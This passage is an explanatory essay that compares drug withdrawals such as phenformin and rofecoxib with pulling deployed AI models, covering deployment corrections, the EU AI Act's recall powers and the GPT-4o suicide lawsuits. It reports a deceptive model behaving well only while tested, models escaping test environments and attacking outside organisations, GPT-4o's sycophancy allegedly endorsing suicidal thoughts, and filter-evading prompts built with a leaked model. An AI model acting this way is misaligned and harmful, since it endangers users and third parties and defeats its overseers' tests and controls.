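# What drug withdrawals teach about pulling a deployed AI model

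## How drugs and AI models are taken off the market

A market withdrawal ends the supply of a product, by the maker's choice or on a regulator's order. Drug withdrawals have a long history. Agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve drugs based on clinical trials, but sometimes learn that a drug does more harm than good only after many people have started taking it. By then some patients depend on it, and the agency has to decide how fast to withdraw it. AI developers and governments have begun to face a similar decision about AI models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents. People organise their work around a model and some grow attached to it, and its dangers can also emerge late.

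A recall goes further than a withdrawal because it retrieves or disables copies of the product that users already have. A suspension stops supply until someone settles a safety question. A phase-out is a withdrawal that the maker or regulator announces in advance, with a set period for users to switch to something else.

### Why some harms appear only after approval

The trials behind a drug's approval typically enrol a few thousand patients and follow most of them for months. They can show whether a drug lowers blood sugar, but they are too small and too short to reveal a reaction that is very rare or takes a decade to develop. Trials also tend to leave out the frailest patients, who may well take the drug once it is approved.

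Suppose a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000, and the company tests it on 3,000. Each patient has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding harm, so the chance that all 3,000 avoid it is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 0.74. The trial therefore has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the company would need about 30,000 patients. If a million people later take the drug, it will harm about 100 of them. Finding no cases among 3,000 patients is therefore weak evidence of safety, since it rules out (at 95 per cent confidence) only rates above roughly 1 in 1,000.

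Even when a case does occur, the investigators may not recognise it. Phenformin, a diabetes pill that the US government took off the general market in 1977, could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. *Epidemiology of lactic acidosis in type 2 diabetes patients with metformin*, a study of a related drug, gives phenformin's reported rate as 40 to 64 cases per 100,000 patient-years. At that rate, a one-year trial of 3,000 patients would produce one or two cases on average and have a 70 to 85 per cent chance of producing at least one. But lactic acidosis usually accompanies another serious condition, such as sepsis or heart failure, so a doctor who saw a single case would have had good reason to blame something other than the drug.

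Tests of AI models miss dangers for partly different reasons than drug trials do. Sample size is less of a problem, because a developer can run a model on a million test prompts, while no company can dose a million volunteers. The bigger problem is that test prompts differ from what users and attackers will write. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for dealing with models that prove dangerous after release, lists several reasons tests can miss a risk. Testing methods were immature, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all. Some dangers arise only when a model meets other systems or malicious users, and others build up slowly. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

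A phenformin tablet had the same chemistry in 1977 as on the day the drug was approved, but an AI model can become more capable after release. Users connect it to outside tools, find better ways of prompting it, or run it in a loop as an agent that sets its own sub-goals. The developer's tests covered none of this, so a clean test result goes out of date faster for a model than for a drug.

### The measures open to drug regulators

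Regulators rarely start with removal. The table lists measures from mildest to harshest. In the European Union, the "licensing authority" is the European Commission for medicines with an EU-wide licence and a national agency for medicines with a national licence. The Commission acts on the scientific advice of the European Medicines Agency.

| Measure | What it does | Who decides in the US | Who decides in the EU |
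| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter to doctors | Warns prescribers of a new risk | The maker, often at the FDA's request | The maker, in wording it agrees with the regulator |
| Label change | Alters the official information on doses, risks and unsuitable patients | The maker or the FDA | The maker applies; the licensing authority approves or can insist |
| Boxed warning | Sets the gravest risk in a box on the label | The FDA | No standing category, though boxed text is possible in exceptional cases |
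| Restricted access | Limits supply to approved users under set conditions | The FDA | The licensing authority, as a condition of the licence |
| Suspension | Halts supply until the safety question is settled | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, for an immediate halt | The licensing authority; in urgent cases a national agency on its own territory |
| Withdrawal | Ends the approval | The FDA, after offering a hearing | The licensing authority |

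Letters, label changes and boxed warnings inform doctors and patients without limiting a drug's supply. They help only if somebody reads them and prescribes differently. Restricted access is the mildest measure that stops some people from getting the drug. The US restricts access through the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which Congress created in 2007 in the same law that allowed the FDA to order safety changes to labels instead of negotiating them.

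The FDA can end a drug's approval, but most US withdrawals are formally voluntary, made by the company at the agency's request. One reason is that withdrawing approval can be slow. In the federal code of regulations, eCFR's *§ 314.150 Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* requires the FDA to notify the maker and offer it a hearing first, and a contested hearing can take a long time. Another reason is that the FDA generally cannot order a drug recall (controlled substances are an exception), although it can order the recall of a medical device. For drugs, it can request a recall and go to court if the company refuses.

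Companies rarely wait for a formal order. A company that keeps selling a drug after the FDA has publicly asked it to stop can expect lawsuits, and doctors will stop prescribing the drug anyway. A withdrawal can therefore be legally voluntary even when the company had little choice. Counting only formal orders would badly underestimate how often the FDA brings about a withdrawal.

### The emergency power and phenformin

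The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as amended, also allows the Secretary to suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health", and hold the hearing afterwards. The Secretary cannot delegate this decision to the FDA. Under a companion rule in the eCFR, the suspension of a brand-name drug also suspends its generic copies.

A Secretary first used the power in 1977, against phenformin. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee had voted unanimously for the drug's removal, and in January 1977 its label changed. In April a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned the Secretary to declare an imminent hazard. The FDA opened ordinary withdrawal proceedings on 6 May and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. Hearings in the ordinary proceedings were due to start in October. On 25 July the Secretary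 suspended the approvals and gave the makers 90 days to end general marketing.

Seven physicians and six diabetic patients sued to stop him. The judge, Corcoran, in *Memorandum and Order*, set out the estimates behind the decision. The FDA's Bureau of Drugs put the incidence of lactic acidosis at between 0.25 and 4 cases per 1,000 users a year, and about half of those patients died. That meant between 4 and 60 deaths a month. Ordinary proceedings would have taken another six to twelve months, during which the Bureau expected anywhere from 10 to 700 deaths. (The lower figure does not follow from the monthly one, since four deaths a month for six months makes 24.)

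The Secretary acted on an estimate whose upper end was fifteen times its lower end, and the true figure may well have been close to the lower end. The monthly and yearly death figures together imply about 370,000 users. The rate in the metformin study, 0.4 to 0.64 cases per 1,000 patient-years, is near the bottom of the Bureau's range. At that rate, with half the cases fatal, there would have been roughly six to ten deaths a month.

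He applied five criteria:

- how severe the harm could be while ordinary proceedings ran their course
- how likely the drug was to cause it in that time
- what risk patients would run if they lost the drug at once, given the other treatments and the time needed to adjust to them
- how likely the ordinary process was to end in withdrawal anyway
- whether some other approach could protect the public

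The plaintiffs objected that the hazard was not imminent, since much of the data was old and officials had been discussing it for months. Corcoran declined to read "imminent hazard" as meaning a crisis. Following earlier pesticide cases, he held that a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the administrative process was enough. On this reading, imminence depends partly on how slow the regulator is, because a longer procedure allows more harm to occur and so makes it easier to justify acting before it ends.

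The plaintiffs also argued that better labelling might have been enough. The Secretary had concluded that new labels would reduce use too slowly, and the court found this conclusion reasonable given the projected deaths. Corcoran was most troubled by the harm to patients who would lose the drug, but he judged that the possible loss of life outweighed it.

The first use of the harshest emergency measure in US drug law was a phase-out. The Secretary allowed 90 days for it and arranged limited distribution to the small number of patients whose benefit from phenformin outweighed the risk. The plaintiffs called both steps unlawful, but Corcoran upheld them because he could not believe that Congress had meant the power to be usable only in an "immediate and unequivocal manner". On the Bureau's figures, 90 more days of unchanged prescribing would have meant 12 to 180 deaths, though the real number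 was presumably lower as doctors moved patients to other treatments.

### The measures open to AI developers

No comparable set of measures existed for AI in 2023, when O'Brien and colleagues proposed one. Their "deployment corrections" fall into five groups, which they partly borrowed from earlier work on safety controls.

A developer can limit who uses a model by blocking particular people or groups, or by keeping a list of approved customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. It can limit how often the model is used by capping the number of prompts a user can send in an hour, or the number of applications that other companies can build on the model. To limit the model's capabilities, the developer can filter out answers that look like malware or viral genomes, reduce the amount of text the model can take into account, withdraw the option of further training for special tasks,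 or require a person's approval before the model acts. It can also limit what the model is used for by barring it from high-stakes applications or cutting it off from tools such as a web browser.

A developer can shut down a model to different degrees. The developer can pull the model from the market, cut power to the machines that run it, or destroy its files. It can also bar any re-release until an independent reviewer approves it, which is close to what drug regulators call suspension.

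The list has no equivalent of the milder drug measures, such as the letter to doctors or the boxed warning. A warning about a drug goes to a trained prescriber, who decides which patients should have the drug. Most people who use an AI model have no prescriber, and a warning does nothing to stop someone who wants to use the model to harm others. But unlike a drug regulator, a developer can halve every user's usage limit in an afternoon and restore it the following week.

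O'Brien and colleagues intended developers to combine these measures to suit the threat. In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts, and users discover that the model can now run as a persistent agent. Some use such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit, except for approved customers in fields such as emergency services and energy. Some months later, after identifying the culprits, it lifts the restored limit.

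The paper predicted that a shutdown would be much harder on users than any targeted limit, because it can break products that other firms have built on the model. In some industries, people could die as a result. Earlier withdrawals were easier because they came before many people could have depended on the models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. The paper warned that companies would grow less willing to pull a model as more products came to rely on it. It urged developers to decide in advance the thresholds for action, who has the authority to act, and the fallback for customers who need one.

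### Hosted and open-weight models

The effect of shutting down a model depends on who holds its files, especially its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the developer controls, and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models work this way. When the developer switches off a hosted model, all users lose it at the same moment, so withdrawal and recall are the same act. A drug regulator cannot achieve this, because tablets stay in bathroom cabinets for months after the last shipment, and retrieving them depends on pharmacists, letters and chance. The developer of a hosted model can also replace the current version with an earlier one, which is called a rollback.

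A developer can shut down every copy of a model only while it controls all copies of the weights. It loses that control if a business partner has a copy or a thief takes one. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues put keeping control of access first among their recommendations.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly in effect gives up the ability to withdraw it later. Anyone can download the files and run them on their own machines. The developer can take down the download page, and other sites can delete the copies they offer, which will put off some newcomers. But every existing copy still works, and its owner can alter it, remove the safeguards and pass it on. Leftover tablets eventually run out or expire, but model files don't. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework because the restrictions they discussed are "largely unenforceable" for such models.

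Attackers can also use an open-weight model to get past the safeguards of a hosted one. In another of the paper's scenarios, they use a leaked model to devise prompts that get through a rival company's filters, faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping the service running for approved customers only, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model for everyone. It restores the service after training its defences against the leaked model.

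### Who can order an AI model's removal

Drug agencies can take a drug off the market by withdrawing the approval they granted. Neither the US nor the EU licenses general-purpose AI models before sale, so a government that wants a model removed has no approval to withdraw and needs some other legal power.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request providers of general-purpose models to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). It may also request that they comply with the Act's other duties or take measures to reduce a risk. If a provider does not comply with a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August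 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. According to a recital to the Act in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, providers also have procedural rights under the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement. These include a right to be heard before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases.

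The article's wording is looser than the phenformin criteria. A request to reduce risk must follow an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, but a withdrawal only has to meet the general test of being necessary and appropriate. The article also doesn't mention the danger to existing users of suddenly losing the model, although the similar danger to patients of losing the drug was the Secretary's third criterion in 1977. The principle of proportionality in EU law would probably make that danger relevant, but no case has yet shown how much weight it would get.

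National authorities have a separate power over "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in recruitment or medical care. They can withdraw or recall a system if its provider persistently fails to meet formal requirements, according to a summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

The Commission has spoken publicly about using its power over general-purpose models. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked its spokesman Thomas Regnier what it could do about them under the AI Act. He replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised recall in public in connection with specific incidents, but judged a recall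 unlikely. On 14 September, Regnier added that companies must prove their services are safe in order to operate in the EU, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. Drug law requires such proof before a drug is approved. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, but they don't need a regulator's approval before they start selling.

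So far, the Commission has only requested information. In late August it sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers, mostly ones with which it had no informal contact. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed after the AI Office found the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. Both companies' models had got out of test environments during the summer. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three outside organisations.

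By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Their legal basis is uncertain, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. Even if that argument succeeds, withdrawal is poorly suited to such cases, because it protects the public from what customers do with a model, and a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it may not be on the market.

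The US appears to have no comparable statute. The FDA can order the recall of AI software that counts as a medical device, and the Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models as part of settlements over deception or misuse of personal data. Neither agency can use these powers against a general-purpose model merely because it is dangerous. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not authorize recalls. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral pledged under a French initiative to have shutdown mechanisms, though a French safety group said the initiative lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

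According to a report carried by Euronext, the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026 through an export-control directive against access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by disabling the models for all users. Export controls govern who may receive a technology. The phenformin order required findings and a hearing, and federal law seems to have no comparable process for deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous for anyone to use.

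## The case for pulling a dangerous product at once

Whatever legal power a government or company uses to remove a product, someone has to decide how much evidence of harm is enough. One position sets the bar low and calls for fast action. The Health Research Group took it when it petitioned against phenformin. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Total harm grows with the number of people exposed and with every month of delay.
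2. Milder measures, such as warnings and monitoring, often do little to reduce the harm.
3. The maker earns money for as long as the product stays on sale, so it has a reason to dispute the evidence and put off studies that might settle the matter.
4. So once there is credible evidence of serious harm, the maker should have to prove that the product is safe enough to keep selling, and should stop selling it until then.

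The burden of proof is on the company before a drug is approved, but in practice it shifts to the regulator afterwards. Supporters of immediate withdrawal would return it to the company. US law is already closer to this than US practice, since the FDA can withdraw an approval when new evidence shows that a drug "is not shown to be safe", which is less than proof that it is dangerous.

Much depends on what evidence of harm counts as credible. Rofecoxib and troglitazone, two drugs that stayed on the US market for years after the first warnings, show that waiting for better evidence can harm patients.

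### Rofecoxib

The FDA approved rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. Its selling point was that it relieved arthritis with fewer ulcers and bleeds than older anti-inflammatory drugs. Merck tested this in the VIGOR trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. About half took 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day, and the rest took 500 mg of naproxen, an older drug, twice a day. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, the two worked equally well against arthritis, and rofecoxib roughly halved serious gut damage.

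Patients taking rofecoxib also had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the rates as 0.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent, or about 20 people compared with 4 in groups of about 4,000. Merck sent the results to the FDA in June 2000.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean that rofecoxib causes heart attacks or that naproxen prevents them, as aspirin does. The investigators favoured the naproxen explanation. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks, while daily aspirin prevents perhaps a third of first heart attacks. But there were few heart attacks in the trial, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fivefold ratio runs from about 1.7 to 15. At the bottom of that range, naproxen would only have had to prevent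 about 40 per cent. The explanation was strained, but the trial alone could not rule it out. A trial of celecoxib, a related drug, found no extra heart risk, but it was a poor comparison because, as *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* points out, it let patients take low-dose aspirin and used different comparison drugs.

Supporters of immediate removal would say that the VIGOR trial of Vioxx was credible evidence of serious harm, and that Merck should have suspended sales in 2000. The FDA reviewed the heart risk in February 2001. Researchers urged it to ask for another safety trial, but it required only precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The new label appeared in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results. Sales stayed at around $2.5 billion a year, so the warning doesn't seem to have put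 many doctors off.

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a Merck trial of whether rofecoxib could stop growths in the colon from coming back. Its 2,586 patients took either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, half the VIGOR dose, or a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 thrombotic events (those caused by blood clots, such as heart attacks and strokes) on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, in groups of about the same size. That is 3.6 per cent against 2 per cent, or about one extra event for every 65 people treated. Because the comparison was with a placebo, the difference could not be explained by a comparison drug protecting the heart. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004.

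David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated the damage in *The Lancet* in 2005. They started from about 107 million US prescriptions, about 18 per cent of them for high doses. They assumed that high doses multiplied the risk of a heart attack by five, as in VIGOR, and ordinary doses by two, as in APPROVe. They applied these multipliers to background rates of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years and got 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease. About 44 per cent of such cases in the US were fatal, which would mean 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, attributes to them a similar figure of 40,000 to 60,000.

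Merck and senior FDA officials disputed the estimate, and it is less certain than its range suggests, because the range allows only for uncertainty in the background rate and takes the two multipliers as given. The same paper also analysed patient records from a Californian health plan and found lower multipliers, measured against celecoxib, of about 3.6 at high doses and 1.5 at ordinary ones. Using those would cut the estimate to roughly 50,000 to 80,000. It would fall further if the risk appeared only after about 18 months of use, as Merck argued from APPROVe, because people who took the drug briefly would not have been harmed.

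A worldwide estimate of 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events is much weaker. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* gets this figure by multiplying APPROVe's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users. The calculation gives someone who took rofecoxib for two weeks the same added risk as a trial patient who took it for years.

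Rofecoxib was on the US market for 64 months, 51 of them after VIGOR reached the FDA. Even if there were only 50,000 cases, spread evenly over the 64 months, about 40,000 would have come in those 51 months, or nearly 800 a month.

Waiting for doctors' reports to settle the question would probably have taken even longer. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90 per cent of serious drug reactions. The reporting systems are particularly bad at picking up harms that are common anyway, such as a heart attack in a 65-year-old with arthritis, because they don't surprise anyone.

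The evidence that Merck's interests slowed things down is more mixed. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that documents released in litigation showed that data had been manipulated to play down safety results. The published report of another rofecoxib trial, ADVANTAGE, left out some patients' deaths, and its lead author later said that Merck had written the first draft. But Merck withdrew the drug voluntarily in the same month that the APPROVe results came out. Its interest in sales seems to have affected which trials it ran and how it presented them more than what it did once the evidence was conclusive. That might be a reason to order a trial instead of a withdrawal, but a trial of heart risk would have taken two or three years, and the argument for suspension is about who should bear the risk in the meantime.

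### Troglitazone and the missing liver tests

Rofecoxib's label described a risk for doctors to consider, but the label for troglitazone (Rezulin), a diabetes pill, called for monthly liver tests. Troglitazone went on sale in 1997 and caused liver failure in rare cases. Glaxo Wellcome withdrew it in Britain that December, about two months after its launch there, but Warner-Lambert kept selling it in the US until March 2000.

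During those years the FDA tried to control the risk with repeated label changes and letters to doctors. Doctors were to test a patient's liver enzymes before treatment and then monthly, and to stop the drug if the levels rose too high. The plan was reasonable in theory, since most patients would keep a useful drug and the few in danger would stop taking it in time.

In a study published in *JAMA* in 2001, David Graham and colleagues checked whether doctors did the tests. They divided about 7,600 patients in a large managed-care organisation into four groups by which version of the advice was in force when treatment began. The share of patients tested before starting treatment rose from 15 per cent in the earliest group to 45 per cent in the last. But in every group, fewer than 5 per cent had received all the recommended tests by the third month.

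*A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol* (Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy, 2003; this is Maqual Graham, not David) found much the same at a Veterans Affairs hospital. Doctors there had tested 40 per cent of troglitazone patients at the start and fully monitored 6 per cent. For rosiglitazone, a newer drug of the same type whose label called for less frequent tests, the figures were 71 and 54 per cent. The hospital was evidently able to monitor patients, so monthly tests may have been too demanding, though a chart review at one hospital can't establish that.

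If a test prevents every liver failure among the patients who get it, but only 5 per cent get it, 95 per cent of the harm remains. Liver tests for patients on troglitazone would not have prevented every failure even if every patient had been tested on schedule, because some went from a normal result to liver failure in less than a month.

Several common safeguards on AI models also depend on users following instructions. Terms of use forbid certain requests, users state their own age, and a notice under the chat window advises people to check important answers. Eight US state attorneys general attacked such safeguards when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states call the company's safety measures a façade, including the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that it claimed for its app. They also say users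 can easily get around some of the guardrails.

Troglitazone is a poor guide to safeguards that run on the developer's own servers, such as filters and usage caps, because these work without the user's cooperation, although some users will try to bypass them. A developer can also check compliance far more easily than the FDA could. Graham's figures appeared in 2001, a year after troglitazone left the market, whereas a developer can use its logs to count within days how many people carried on after a warning. If a developer relies on a warning to justify keeping a risky model available, a regulator can reasonably ask for that number.

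### The GPT-4o lawsuits

In AI, plaintiffs' lawyers and state attorneys general make the argument most directly, and their main example is GPT-4o. This OpenAI model was unusually warm and tended to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back within days after users protested, and retired it in February 2026.

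The litigation has grown quickly. In November 2025, lawyers asked the California courts to handle eight suits together. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request in February and covered twelve suits. By 1 December 2026 there were 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) from Focal News, a local news site. The eight states and Florida are suing separately, over a wider range of complaints.

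Five of the first eight ChatGPT product liability suits concern deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the plaintiffs' unproven allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

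The lawyers' case is mostly about design. In the petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order, they allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, failed to warn users, and built in features that encouraged dependency. These allegedly included a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going, and constant availability. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group behind many of the suits, calls the release a "deliberate and voluntary decision". Its director, Meetali Jain, accuses OpenAI of treating the public "like guinea pigs".

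In most of the suits, the plaintiffs say OpenAI should never have sold GPT-4o in that form, but the family of Austin Gordon, who was 40, objects to OpenAI bringing it back after withdrawing it. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) recounts their allegation that he had become deeply attached to GPT-4o and stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced it. They say he went back when OpenAI restored the old model, and told it that he had "lost something" in the change. He later killed himself, after GPT-4o had written what his family calls a "suicide lullaby".

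OpenAI denies liability. In its answer to the first of the death suits, over 16-year-old Adam Raine, it attributed his death at least partly to misuse. It said that its terms barred anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm, and barred under-18s from using it at all without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that is accurate, it counts against the claim that the model simply encouraged him. But a boy in crisis followed neither OpenAI's rules nor its warnings, as the troglitazone studies would lead one to expect.

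Focal News reports that OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Under strict product liability, a company must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care, while someone harmed by a service generally has to prove carelessness. The families reply that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects in a product like any other.

The rulings have been mainly about procedure. The February order decided where judges would hear the cases and paused challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported this, and Raine's father had opposed it. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). At the start of December, Focal News still described whether ChatGPT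 is a product or a service as a central legal question. A defence based on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, looks weaker than it did. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that courts had rejected its use for chatbots.

A count of lawsuits can't settle whether GPT-4o caused deaths. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, so among 800 million weekly users (ChatGPT's reported figure around the time of the retirement) one would expect some 72,000 suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the rate by 1 per cent, the roughly 700 additional deaths would not be noticeable in the total. Neither would a 1 per cent fall, if it had talked some people out of suicide. It took a placebo-controlled trial to solve the same problem with rofecoxib, but nobody is going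 to run a trial that assigns suicidal people to a sycophantic chatbot.

Unlike the rofecoxib patients, the families have a record of what the product did. No one can tell by looking at a blocked artery whether a pill caused it, but a court can read months of conversation and see whether the model discouraged a suicide or helped to plan it. These conversations are strong evidence of how the model behaved, though weaker evidence of what would have happened without it.

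Removing GPT-4o earlier also might not have ended the problem. One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, and by then OpenAI had retired GPT-4o. If ChatGPT contributed to his death, GPT-4o was not the only dangerous model.

The claim that OpenAI profited from delay has some support. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report carried by The Star, says that the company made its chatbot riskier for some people while trying to make it appeal to more. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began receiving strange emails from users who said their conversations with the chatbot had revealed the mysteries of the universe. OpenAI has said that it restored GPT-4o because some paying subscribers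 needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. That reason is commercial, but it is also consistent with listening to customers. By January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing the model each day, so it is hard to believe that much revenue still depended on it, though Dupré notes that this was still hundreds of thousands of people.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

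The case for acting at once is strongest when a product can cause irreversible harm, such as death, and its removal can be reversed. Drugs seldom come back after a withdrawal, but a developer can restore a hosted model overnight, as OpenAI did in August 2025. Suspending an AI model by mistake should therefore do less harm than withdrawing a drug by mistake, provided that users can manage without the model for a few weeks.

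The case for pulling a product at once is also strong when it harms people who never used it. An arthritis patient who knows about a drug's heart risk might sensibly accept it to avoid a bleeding ulcer, but Suzanne Adams had no such choice. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, and the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI has failed to halt a federal suit over the deaths, though that does not decide whether the allegations are true. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in another case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

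Rofecoxib and troglitazone mostly harmed the people who took them, so their withdrawals offer little evidence about harm to third parties. If anything, the case for removing a model that helps its users hurt others is stronger than these examples suggest.

Weak evidence is a bigger difficulty. A large trial records dozens of possible side effects. If a harmless drug is tested for 20 independent ones, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. A rule that suspended a drug on any such signal would take many good drugs off the market. VIGOR's result was much stronger, because the difference was large and heart attacks are serious. But the argument still needs a standard for how strong a signal has to be, and the word "credible" is too vague to provide one.

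The argument for immediate withdrawal is weakest when people can't safely stop using the product. Rofecoxib was easy to withdraw at once because patients could switch to another painkiller the next morning. But someone who suddenly stops taking an anti-seizure drug can have a fatal seizure, so a regulator that removed one overnight could kill some patients. Phenformin's users got 90 days to change treatment for a similar reason.

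It isn't clear which of these GPT-4o resembles. Gordon went without it for several days, and by his family's account he was frustrated but alive. His relief when it came back also suggests that he had come to rely on it heavily.

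## The case for phasing a product out

Austin Gordon managed without GPT-4o for a few days, but many users of drugs and AI models can't switch that quickly. A patient may need to taper the dose, or try a second drug while the first is still available as a fallback. A doctor with 200 patients on the same drug can't see them all in a week. A company that has built software on an AI model has to test the replacement before it switches, and it will probably put the work off until it knows the old model's shutdown date. Supporters of a phase-out conclude that stopping a product suddenly is itself a hazard, which a known end date reduces.

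A product being phased out keeps doing harm until the end date, so a phase-out makes sense only if it prevents more harm from switching than the product causes in the meantime. Both harms are hard to measure. The best attempt to measure the harm a product does during a phase-out comes from Britain, where a dangerous painkiller stayed on sale for three years after the authorities decided to remove it.

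### Co-proxamol

Co-proxamol combined paracetamol with dextropropoxyphene, a weak opioid that in overdose stops the breathing and disturbs the heart. A fatal dose was not much larger than a normal one. Between 1997 and 1999, people in England and Wales used co-proxamol for suicide more often than any other single drug, and it accounted for 766 deaths, about a fifth of all suicides by drug poisoning.

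In January 2005 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British regulator, announced that co-proxamol would leave the market by the end of 2007. It told doctors not to start new patients on the drug and to move existing ones to alternatives, beginning with paracetamol and ibuprofen. Patients who found the change difficult could still get co-proxamol on ordinary prescriptions until it was withdrawn.

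Suicides with co-proxamol were already falling before the announcement, from 261 in 2000 to 189 in 2004, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the withdrawal credit for a decline that had begun without it. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of withdrawal of co-proxamol on prescribing and deaths from drug poisoning*, dealt with this by using an interrupted time series. They fitted a straight line to the 28 quarters before the announcement and extended it, to estimate how many people would have died anyway. They then let the line shift and change slope after the announcement:

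deaths in quarter *t* = *a* + *bt* + *D* × (*c* + *d*(*t* − 28))

Here *D* is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it. The first part, *a* + *bt*, is the old trend. The part in brackets is the estimated effect, which combines an immediate jump (*c*) and a change in slope (*d*). The researchers calculated the effect at the midpoint of the later period and multiplied it by the number of quarters.

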